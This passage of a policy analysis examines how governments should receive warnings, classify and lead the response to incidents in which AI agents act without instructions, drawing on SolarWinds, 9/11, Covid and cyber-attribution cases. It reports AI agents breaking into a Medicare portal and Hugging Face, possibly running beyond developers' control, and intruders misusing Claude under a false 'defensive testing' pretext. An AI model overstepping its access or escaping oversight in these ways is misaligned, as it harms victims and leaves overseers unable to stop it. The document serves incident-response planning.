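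Services Australia had already agreed to 10 recommendations from an earlier audit by the national audit office (ANAO) to tighten its handling of cyber incidents. These included clearer roles and time limits for investigations, according to FST's *National audit exposes cyber security failings among Govt entities*. Time limits might have shortened the five days. They would not have shortened the next four unless written procedures had also listed an AI agent acting without instructions as a reason to call the AI Safety Institute. Government agencies can be slow to report too. According to the headline of Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026), Australian agencies' delay is about as long as OpenAI's.

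### What Australia decided to change

Albanese made the breach public on September 24. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so through a public mailbox (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). The government set up a taskforce to investigate the incident and consider whether anyone had committed an offense. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review with the cyber and AI safety agencies. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* call for advice on reporting obligations, thresholds and pathways, and on how agencies escalate a report. OpenAI separately promised to fund a taskforce of local experts from outside the company to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year.

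The government published the review's 18 recommendations on November 10 and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the findings, which explain the nine days better than the recommendations do. PM&C's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's own processes were "well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity" but not designed to identify novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure whether, or to what extent, the incident was new, so nobody considered early on what it meant for policy across the government.

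That finding fits Allison's model, since Australia had a working cyber routine and its staff followed it. Leaders could not have intervened during the nine days because they did not yet know there was a problem.

The third recommendation is that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines. The fourth is legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. The eighth is that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offense for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose large penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One of the six duties under consideration is to notify the government of incidents rapidly. Albanese did not directly answer when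 reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

### SolarWinds, which a private company found first

Governments have depended on companies for warnings before. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates from that spring onward. The intruders then went further into the systems of a smaller number, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The federal government's intrusion detection system, EINSTEIN, mainly detected known attack patterns, and the patterns in this attack were new. In May 2020 the Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a server running Orion, but its investigators did not realize what they had found.

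FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered the compromise in December. Its staff had noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account, and the employee said it was not theirs. FireEye announced on December 8 that it had been hacked and soon traced the intrusion to Orion. By December 13 the compromise was public, and CISA had ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software.

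The government acted within hours once it had a usable warning, because CISA already had the power to issue emergency directives and agencies knew how to carry them out. Sharing the news across agencies was still awkward. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in February 2021 that the company's federal contracts restricted it from telling one agency that another had been attacked.

FireEye had no general legal duty to tell the government about the attack, but it came forward because, as a victim and a seller of security services, it had good reasons to. An AI developer whose own agent has broken into someone else's system may face lawsuits, regulatory action and bad press if it reports the break-in, so governments have less reason to expect the kind of voluntary report that helped them in 2020.

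### Who has to report, and how soon

Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. The main rules differ in what counts as an incident and how long developers have to report one.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
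| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Large developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours from learning of the incident or having reasonable grounds to believe in it |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
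| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, to the same bodies | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |
| US practices of October 2026 | Companies that train or test highly capable agents, to the federal government | A control incident | Voluntary |

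The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadlines for reporting it. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control of a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only part of the definition that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

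The Medicare breach would probably not have met that definition. Nobody died or was hurt, and nothing public suggests that the agent set out to deceive OpenAI. The European definition of a serious incident also focuses on harm that has already happened to people's health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code of practice is broader because it has a category for cybersecurity breaches. A similar breach of a European ministry by a model on the EU market might well count, but the actual case is a poor fit because the model was unreleased and the victim was Australian.

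If each deadline had applied from August 12, the 15-day limit would have brought the report forward by 14 days, the five-day limit by 24 and the 72-hour limit by 26. Even a duty to report on the same day would have removed only 29 of the 92 days. All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or has grounds to suspect it, so they can't shorten the 54 days before that, which only better monitoring could do. They also don't require the receiving agency to read the report.

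The United States has no general federal duty of this kind for AI developers, only the voluntary October practices and the White House task force's planned early-warning system. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it takes effect through a rule that CISA has to write. It also puts the duty on the organization that was attacked, and in the Medicare case that organization did not know about the attack.

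A company that wants to report voluntarily also has to consider its legal risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another under its rules, and it limits how regulators can use what they share. Congress let the law lapse on September 30, 2025, revived it that November until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30, 2026. With expiry dates this close together, a company's lawyers have to check whether the protection is in force before they approve a report, which takes up time in the first hours of an emergency. The law probably covers a description of the weakness an AI agent exploited, but it may not cover the agent's instructions, its training history or the developer's guess about why it misbehaved, which officials would need to judge whether it could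 happen again.

### Choices in designing a channel

Australia will have to settle several questions before its legislation is ready, and so will any government that wants earlier warnings. The developer or operator running the agent should have the first duty to report, because it holds the logs. PM&C's review also says that developers can see their models' behavior best. But a developer may not know that its agent has got out. OpenAI did not know for up to 54 days. Victims, cloud companies and employees therefore need a way to report as well, and officials could compare their reports with the developer's.

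A "failure to prevent" offense gives companies a reason to control their agents, but it may also discourage them from recording that an agent got out of their control. This is a reason to pair the offense with the review's fourth recommendation, which cites Australia's existing "limited use" rules. These restrict what the government may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. Under a similar arrangement in American aviation, pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which is not their regulator, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection should cover the report and not the underlying conduct, or a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

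The first warning should go to a single desk that is staffed at all hours. California sends reports to its emergency managers, New York to its financial regulator and the EU to its AI Office, so one incident could require several filings in different formats before anyone had called the victim. Governments could agree that a report to one desk counts for all of them, at least for the first day. The desk then needs a list of the people it must tell immediately. In Australia, the technical agencies finished most of their work before the policy officials heard anything. Telling both groups at the same time takes only one more phone call, and the policy officials can still decide that they don't need to act.

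A company that sends a warning and gets no acknowledgment within an hour should telephone, and both sides should already have each other's numbers. Having the numbers also protects against hoaxes, because an official can call the company back on a known number before acting on a message that claims to come from it. OpenAI had contacts in Canberra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September.

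### What a lower threshold costs

It is harder to say how sure a company should be before it reports. Waiting for proof delays the warning, but reporting every oddity creates so many false alarms that officials may stop paying attention. A false warning at the wrong moment can also be dangerous, as past nuclear alerts have been.

A short calculation shows the size of the problem. Let R be the number of real incidents in a year and H the number of harmless events that look odd enough to examine. Let d be the share of real incidents that cross the reporting threshold, and f the share of harmless events that cross it too. Then:

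false alarms per real report = (H × f) / (R × d)

Suppose developers' monitoring flags 100,000 unusual episodes a year, of which 20 are real incidents. These figures are invented, but the pattern of few real incidents among many flagged episodes does not depend much on them.

| Threshold for reporting | Real incidents reported | False alarms | False alarms per real report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed (d = 50%, f = 0.01%) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
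| Reasonable belief (d = 80%, f = 0.1%) | 16 | 100 | about 6 |
| Any suspicion (d = 95%, f = 1%) | 19 | 1,000 | about 53 |

Lowering the reporting threshold from confirmation to reasonable belief adds six real incidents and 90 false alarms, or 15 per incident. The next step down adds only three more incidents, with 300 false alarms for each. The ratio gets worse because harmless events outnumber real ones by about 5,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real reports. If there were only two real incidents a year, each ratio in the table would be ten times as high.

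Whether 1,000 false alarms is too many depends on who receives them. The Australian Signals Directorate responded to 1,524 cyber incidents in the year to June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Says AI Could Shorten the Time Needed to Exploit Cyber Flaws* (2026). The extra load would be noticeable but not absurd. At four hours each, about 1,000 reports would occupy between two and three full-time officers, while keeping one person at a desk day and night already takes about five. But a minister who got three such calls a day would soon stop answering.

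This is a reason for having two thresholds, a low one for reports to the desk and a higher one for waking senior officials. Suppose the desk's officers call the developer, check the logs and pass on 95 percent of the real incidents but only 2 percent of the false alarms. Of the 19 real incidents and 1,000 false alarms that reach the desk, about 18 and 20 would go up to senior officials. That is roughly one false alarm for each real incident, close to the ratio under the strictest threshold, but with almost twice as many real incidents caught. The gain depends on the second check being quick and on the developer answering the phone. It would shrink if the desk relied on the monitoring system that raised the alarm, because the desk would then tend to repeat that system's mistakes.

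A first report under such a scheme only needs to give the time, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running, and how confident the sender is, with a promise to correct it later. Companies should be able to withdraw a report made in good faith without penalty. The desk should keep withdrawn reports, because odd events that different laboratories dismissed may turn out to have the same cause. OpenAI could have sent such a report on August 12, and its later correction about the credentials would have been routine.

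## Deciding what kind of emergency it is and who leads

After a warning arrives, someone has to decide what kind of event it describes. That decision determines which plan officials open, which agency leads, which legal powers they can use and what they ask first. If they call it a cyberattack, the FBI and CISA take charge, and investigators can seek search warrants. If they call it an outbreak, health officials lead and start looking for patients. In the Medicare case, staff treated the warning as a website flaw and did not ask what had found the flaw.

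Classification therefore matters more than the other early steps. Misclassifying the incident sends people to work on the wrong problem and influences how they interpret new evidence, while a late phone call only delays the response.

### The hijacking procedure on September 11, 2001

In 2001 the American procedure for a hijacking began with the pilot, who would alert air traffic control by radio or by entering the code 7500 on the transponder, the device that broadcasts the plane's identity and altitude. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the news would go up to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) headquarters, where a coordinator would ask the Pentagon for a fighter escort. If the Secretary of Defense's office approved, the order would go down the chain of command of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command. The fighter would then follow five miles behind the airliner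 and report anything unusual.

The 9/11 Commission found that this procedure rested on three assumptions: the plane would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear, there would be time to pass requests through both chains of command, and the hijackers would not use the plane as a missile. All three were false on the morning of the attacks, and the Commission called the procedure "unsuited in every respect" for what was about to happen.

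| Flight | Controllers knew or suspected a hijacking | The military heard | Crash | Military's notice of the hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:37 | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | About 9:20 | 9:34, only that the plane was missing | 9:37 | None |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

The military got its nine minutes of warning because controllers in Boston departed from the procedure. They reported up their own chain, as the rules required, but they also telephoned the air defense sector directly. FAA headquarters had begun to follow the hijacking procedure but had not yet asked the Pentagon for anything. The general responsible for the region told his battle commander to launch the fighters and said "we'll get authorities later".

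American 77 is the clearest case of an emergency being mislabeled. At 8:56 it vanished from the screen of a controller in Indianapolis, who did not know that hijackers had taken any other plane. He concluded that it had suffered a serious electrical or mechanical failure and was gone. His center asked an Air Force rescue unit to look for a downed aircraft and called the West Virginia State Police. For the next eight minutes the plane did not appear on controllers' screens, partly because of how the software processed radar signals. When it reappeared, heading east, they had either stopped looking or were searching to the west, along its planned route. It flew toward Washington undetected for 36 minutes. The controller's guess was reasonable given what he knew. Controllers in Boston and New York knew of other hijackings, which would have changed his guess, but his center did not learn of them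 until about 9:20.

The air defense sector also responded to false alarms. It sent fighters after American 11 more than half an hour after the plane had crashed, because someone at the FAA believed it was still flying. It also tracked Delta 1989, which had not been hijacked and landed safely in Cleveland. Earlier notice of the real hijackings might not have saved anyone, since the fighters that reached Washington had no clearance to shoot.

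The most useful orders on the morning of September 11, 2001 did not require knowing which planes had been hijacked. At 9:25 the FAA's national command center stopped all takeoffs while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea. After the Pentagon was hit, the command center ordered every plane in the air to land, and about 4,500 did so without incident. Decisions that had to go through headquarters took longer. At 9:36 Cleveland's controllers asked whether anyone had requested fighters for United 93. Thirteen minutes later headquarters still had no answer, and it never requested them.

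### Influenza plans and tests for travelers

British officials had a pandemic plan in 2020, but it was for influenza. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had prepared for "the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* explains that the strategy was based on the assumption that a virus would inevitably spread and its effects would probably be mild. The plan was to rely on antiviral drugs until vaccines arrived, not to suppress the virus.

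Hallett accepts that putting influenza first was understandable, since it was and remains the largest predictable threat from a pathogen. But she criticises planners for effectively excluding everything else, even though the SARS coronavirus had killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have caught it in 2002 and 2003. As a result, Britain had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett says the government neither applied nor adapted the 2011 strategy, and eventually abandoned it. Officials lost time because their plan was for a different disease and they then had to improvise a new one.

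In the United States, the testing rules contained the wrong assumption. During most of February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to test people with symptoms who had either traveled to China recently or been in close contact with a known case. Doctors at a hospital in Sacramento wanted to test a seriously ill patient on February 19, but the patient met neither condition. According to the hospital, the CDC ordered the test on February 23, and it came back positive three days later. This was the first known American case without a link to travel or another patient. In a health alert on February 28, the CDC extended testing to people hospitalized with severe illness and no known exposure.

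The virus had been spreading locally for weeks by then. In April, Santa Clara County announced that a resident who died at home on February 6 had been infected, and it cited the CDC's testing criteria as one reason nobody had known. The criteria made sense when every known case was linked to China. But doctors who tested only travelers and their contacts could not find other cases, and the lack of other cases looked like evidence that the virus was not spreading locally. The CDC's faulty first test kits also contributed to the delay, since laboratories would have had to ration tests under any criteria.

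An AI incident desk could make the same mistake if it looked for an AI agent only when a developer had reported one missing, because it would never find an agent whose escape the developer had not noticed. Planners in other fields also tend to prepare for one familiar danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national emergency planning concerned terrorism.

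### Two outages without an attacker

On July 19, 2024, Windows computers crashed at airlines, hospitals, banks and 911 centers around the world. CrowdStrike, a security software company, had sent its customers an update with a defective file. About 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, according to *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024), a Congressional Research Service report.

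An attack could have looked much the same in the first hour. The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident* reports that Anne Neuberger, the White House's cybersecurity adviser, learned of the outage in a 4 a.m. call from the Situation Room. Officials from several agencies checked the effects on the government and then industry by industry, including hospitals and the power supply. Neuberger also called CrowdStrike's chief executive, who assured her that the outage was not malicious. At 11:30 a.m. Eastern time, CISA's alert *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) told the public the same thing, also on the company's word. Neither account describes officials acting as though there had been an attack, and the chair of a later U.S. House hearing recalled that the true cause was known shortly after the outage began.

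The company's account was good evidence in this case because others could check it. They could see that Mac and Linux machines kept working and that technicians could restore a crashed computer by deleting one file. When an AI agent misbehaves, the developer may hold the only logs, so others may be unable to check its account.

The 2016 cyber directive mentions malfunctions, so it was broad enough to cover the CrowdStrike outage. In practice, CISA worked through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a standing partnership with industry to which CrowdStrike already belonged. *JCDC's Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports online meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies and does not mention a coordination group. The plans for pursuing an attacker could not help with the fault itself, but they did apply to the criminals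 who began sending fake repair instructions the same day. The Congressional Research Service observed that the outage was a national security event even though no security breach had caused it.

On November 13, 2026, radar data and radio links became unreliable across the American air traffic system. The FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, with over 3,500 aircraft in the air. *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* (Ma, 2026) reports that the FBI director, the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department joined a call because officials feared a foreign cyberattack. The cause turned out to be maintenance by a contractor who was moving telephone lines from copper to fiber at a remote site. The change flooded routers with more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

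The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, gave two reasons for ruling out a foreign attacker. Officials had seen no online chatter about a hack, and the system recovered once the FAA took the site offline. The second reason is much stronger, because a careful spy service would not boast online and an AI agent might have nobody to boast to. Reporters also asked about SMART, the FAA's new AI system, which makes recommendations to controllers. Duffy said SMART could not have been responsible because it has no connection to the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). That was a good reason to rule out SMART, but it could not rule out an agent that had come in from outside. The homeland security secretary said separately that investigators had found no sign of AI interference but were still working.

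As it did in 2001, the FAA stopped departures before it knew the cause. The order made sense whether the cause was a cyberattack, a bad router or a runaway agent.

### Scoring two AI events

The American severity scale runs from 0 to 5, and a coordination group becomes involved at level 3. Suppose two reports reach Washington on the same morning. In the first, an agent has broken into one government portal and copied some files, and its operator has since shut it down. In the second, a developer has found signs that an agent built on an unreleased model is running on computers the developer cannot identify. The agent has done no visible damage.

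Ranking the two events by visible harm would probably put them in the wrong order, because the portal break-in is nearly over while the second event may just be starting. The break-in would be level 1, or level 2 until officials know which files the agent took. The second event would be level 0, which covers unconfirmed and insignificant events.

The scale does not strictly require this result. Its higher levels refer to harm that officials expect, so a careful official could place the second event at level 3 or above. But that requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to do serious damage, and there are few past cases to base one on. A rough calculation shows how small the probability would need to be for the lower ranking to be right. If the break-in costs $5 million to clean up and the agent at large could do $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is equal when the probability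 of that damage is:

p = $5 million / $10 billion = 1 in 2,000

These amounts are invented. To rank the second event lower, an official would have to believe that the chance was below 1 in 2,000, which would be hard to defend in the first hour. But with this calculation, a large enough imagined disaster can justify any response to any rumor. It would be safer to score whether anybody can stop the agent, because officials can check that. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA partly support this approach, since they say that severity may depend on what the agent did as well as on the impact.

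A simple amendment would add a minimum score. If there is credible evidence that a highly capable agent is running and nobody can locate or stop it, the event would count as at least level 3 until somebody can.

| | Agent in one portal | Agent on unknown computers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | Some copied files | None visible |
| Can anyone stop it? | Yes, its operator has | Not known |
| Level by visible harm | 1 or 2 | 0 |
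| Level by expected harm | 1 or 2 | Anywhere from 2 to 5, depending on a guess |
| Level with the proposed minimum | 1 or 2 | At least 3 |

Officials would need to ask the developer where the model itself is running. An agent can operate from a stranger's computer while sending every request back to a model on the developer's servers. In that case, the developer can cut it off, and the score can come down the same morning. If the agent has copied the model's weights and is running them elsewhere, the developer can't cut it off that way.

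The main objection is that a minimum score could bring in the coordination group too often, given how many escapes researchers suspected in the summer of 2026. The condition that nobody can stop the agent should exclude most cases in which the developer still controls the model. If the group were still brought in too often, that would show that developers have less control over their agents than officials had thought.

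### A provisional label for the first hours

Officials do not have to settle the cause before they act, but they do need a working description that everyone shares and knows to be temporary. A procedure for the first hours could have five steps:

1. Within 15 minutes, write down a provisional label that includes the doubt, such as "computer intrusion, AI agent possibly involved, no known attacker".
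2. Start containment with steps that suit every likely cause and are easy to undo. Disconnect the affected systems, ask the developer to pause the agent, and save the logs before anyone restarts a machine.
3. Name one interim lead agency, and say when its appointment ends.
4. Set a time to reconsider the label, perhaps after two hours and again after six.
5. List the evidence that would change the label, and give a named person the job of looking for each item.

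The times are a matter of judgment. The fifth step is the one that people under pressure are most likely to skip. A list for a suspected AI incident might look like this:

| Evidence | Label it supports |
|---|---|
| The developer's logs match the intrusion, and nobody instructed the agent to do it | Control incident |
| Investigators find hidden commands in material the agent read, or somebody was directing it through a stolen account | Attack by people using AI |
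| The trouble ends when technicians disconnect one piece of equipment, and connecting it again reproduces the fault | Technical failure |
| The activity continues after the developer has shut down every copy it controls | Loss of control, or a separate attacker |

If the Indianapolis controllers had used such a list and labeled the event "lost contact, crash or hijacking", somebody would have had a reason to call the other centers and ask about hijackings. The list itself would not have told them about the hijackings in the east.

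Some evidence suggests that officials can begin work before they agree on the problem. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a range of AI crises and ranked the capabilities under several strategies a government might adopt. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every strategy. The exception was a strategy that counted only measures able to decide the outcome, which favored containing AI systems already in use. The study was a pilot that covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and each judgment rested on at most two ratings, so the results are suggestive at best.

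Provisional labels also tend to become difficult to change, because an official who has told a minister that there has been a cyberattack will find it awkward to give a different explanation two hours later. Every briefing should state when the label expires. The lead could also ask someone from another agency to argue for the most likely alternative, adapting Hallett's advice that British officials should regularly use outside "red teams" to challenge their emergency planning.

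### What each wrong label costs

If officials mistake a control incident for a foreign attack, they may interpret the agent's behavior as part of a hostile plan and keep their findings secret from the developer, whose help they need. If they mistake it for an ordinary fault, technicians may wipe and restart the affected machines, destroying the logs while the agent keeps running elsewhere. If they treat it as a routine security flaw, staff fix one vulnerability and leave the agent free to find another.

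Calling an attack a control incident is also dangerous, and a clever attacker might want officials to blame the AI. Investigators would concentrate on the laboratory while the attackers kept their access, and shutting down one agent would not stop attackers who could direct another.

Suspecting an attack or an AI system when the cause is a broken router is usually the least harmful mistake. In November 2026, that suspicion took up part of a Friday evening for some senior officials. It would do much more harm if the government responded by having a developer switch off a model that hospitals and businesses relied on, so the first containment steps should be narrow and reversible. Such false alarms may become common. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that the mixture of attacks and outages that month could be "the new norm" for months or years.

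### Whether the cyber agencies should lead by default

Somebody has to lead before officials know what kind of emergency it is, and the existing cyber agencies are the best candidates. They have staff on duty at all hours and a legal basis for acting, and CISA's work on the CrowdStrike outage showed that its channels can be useful even when there is no attacker. Making these agencies the default lead would spare officials an argument about responsibility in the first hour, when arguing could do more damage than having a slightly unsuitable agency in charge.

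In the United States, though, three agencies share the lead on cyber incidents, each with a different job, so a default plan would have to put one of them in charge. CISA is the best choice for the first hours because it can help victims and limit damage without knowing who was responsible. The FBI would preserve evidence at the same time. Both agencies would need someone who understands the AI model, and NIST's AI center could provide that person.

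The argument against treating an AI incident as a cyber incident by default is that the lead agency's habits would shape the response. Cyber staff might be slow to recognize an incident in which nobody had attacked a computer. CISA also has no general power to make a developer shut down a model. The companies' roles are unsettled too. In November, NIST listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified.

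Hallett's report recommends that Britain abolish the lead-department model in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of society. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot similarly found that existing institutions could absorb part of a cyber or biological crisis but were much less ready for a loss of control. One loss-of-control scenario needed 12 of the 13 capabilities and had no substitute for any of them. A cyber agency alone could not supply most of those capabilities.

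This is a reason to keep the default but limit it. CISA could lead until the first review, then hand over if the facts require it. If people are falling ill, the health department should take over, and if the main damage is physical, the emergency managers should. If the review finds that a capable AI agent is still running and nobody can stop it, the White House should take the lead because it can direct the Pentagon, the diplomats and the cyber agencies at the same time.

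## Working out whether a hostile state is behind it

Whichever agency leads, the president will soon want to know whether another country is responsible. The answer largely determines whether the government can prosecute, impose sanctions or strike back. Governments have become fairly good at attributing cyberattacks, but they do it by looking for somebody who chose to attack. In a control incident nobody made that choice, and investigators who assume somebody did may blame the wrong country.

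### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes between attributing an attack to a machine, to the person who used it, and to the party ultimately responsible, such as a government that ordered it. Officials may need to identify only the machine to block an attack, but they need to identify the person to make an arrest and the responsible party to punish a country. Naming that party also raises legal and political questions that computer evidence alone cannot settle.

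According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), American investigators first study the intruder's techniques and malware, then look for the servers that sent the commands. They add intelligence, reports from security companies and an analysis of who would want to attack this victim. After testing rival explanations, they say how confident they are. High confidence means they have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but other explanations are possible. Low confidence means the evidence suggests a particular culprit but has significant gaps.

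Political leaders then decide whether to accuse anyone publicly. Governments sometimes call on the culprit to stop, or reserve the right to respond. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that only some public accusations mention evidence and only a few give a level of confidence, so the public often cannot tell whether a finding is nearly certain or only probable.

The process is slow. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which uses a European database of cyber incidents, shows that most public attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. Several famous cases took more than four months:

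| Attack | Became known | US government formally named a culprit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days |
| WannaCry ransomware | May 12, 2017 | December 19, 2017 (North Korea) | 7 months |
| NotPetya malware | June 27, 2017 | February 15, 2018 (Russia) | Almost 8 months |
| Olympic Destroyer malware | February 9, 2018 | October 19, 2020 (Russia) | 32 months |
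| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | April 15, 2021 (Russia) | 4 months |

Officials often have a private view well before a formal finding, while sanctions can come much later. The European Union imposed sanctions over WannaCry in July 2020, more than three years after the attack. The German research institute SWP points to slow coordination among 27 governments and heavy reliance on American and British intelligence as reasons for the delay. In an AI incident, officials would probably have to make decisions without a formal finding for the first few days, and perhaps the first few weeks.

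### Intrusions that looked like Iraq's

In February 1998, intruders got into at least 11 unclassified US military systems while Washington was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, found that the intruders had used Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq (*Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, The Irish Times).

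The evidence was more mixed than that warning suggests. In a February 10 memo, the FBI (1998) traced some connections to the Middle East but most to the United States. The intruders were exploiting a flaw that had been known for about a year, according to the FBI's *SOLAR SUNRISE* (1998), so they did not need a state's resources. In DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, Hamre recalled that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably just hackers, but couldn't be sure because of the overseas element.

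After three weeks, investigators identified two 16-year-olds in California and an older teenager in Israel who had guided them. Days earlier, on February 23, UN secretary-general Kofi Annan had reached an agreement with Baghdad that averted the air strikes. Without it, the United States might have gone to war with Iraq while its officials still wondered whether Iraq had broken into their networks.

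Iraq looked guilty largely because of the timing. But the United States is nearly always in a dispute with some foreign power, so a break-in by an AI agent would often coincide with a dispute by chance.

### Planted clues at the Winter Olympics

On February 9, 2018, malware later called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Wi-Fi and the official website at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of its code resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and some analysts also saw similarities to Chinese groups. The security company Kaspersky then examined a hidden section of the file that records the tools used to build it. That section exactly matched the one in an earlier Lazarus program, but the rest of the file was built with newer tools, which showed that somebody had copied the section to frame Lazarus.

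In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia had a grievance because a doping scandal had forced its athletes to compete as neutrals. The Cipher Brief explains that such tricks can also work by making the public doubt any attribution, which weakens the political will to respond. They can therefore succeed even if they don't fool intelligence agencies, which have other sources.

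The case shows why investigators should not rely on one striking technical match. A state might also plant signs of a runaway AI agent, so a finding that nobody was responsible needs as much checking as an accusation.

### A state-sponsored group that used an American model

Those who suspect a state are often right. The Congressional Research Service lists 44 campaigns against American targets from 2012 to 2024 that the US government attributed to states, and 33 attacks it attributed to criminals. States have also begun to use AI agents. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders using its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, a conclusion in which the company had "high confidence", according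 to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at several operations a second. But people ran the campaign. They chose the targets, told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

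Anthropic could see all this because the instructions went through its own service. It did not publish its evidence that the people worked for the Chinese state, so outsiders will find that claim harder to check than the conclusion that people were in charge.

### The intruder from OpenAI

To the victim, an AI agent that nobody told to attack can look almost the same as one directed by an attacker. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff worked out within days that an autonomous AI system was carrying out the intrusion. But in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face still assumed that there was an attacker, who had either bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or was running an openly available one without restrictions. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack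 is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after the FBI had been told.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to odd activity in its test systems. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

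After the July 19 alert, the two companies needed about a day to connect their cases. Without OpenAI's records, the FBI might have kept looking for a criminal or a spy.

Tracing the attack to OpenAI's machines was correct but, by Lin's distinction, it would have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI, let alone the United States, had ordered it. A foreign government that found the same agents in a ministry's network could easily make that mistake, because it would trace them to American computers.

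### Responses that need a culprit

Governments aim most of their responses to a cyberattack at somebody in particular.

| Response | What it requires | What happens if nobody instructed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment | A person who knowingly broke the law | Nobody ordered the intrusion. Prosecutors could ask whether the company was negligent, but that is a different case. |
| Sanctions | People or organizations with money, trade or travel to restrict | The agent has none of these. If officials name a state by mistake, its people and companies pay. |
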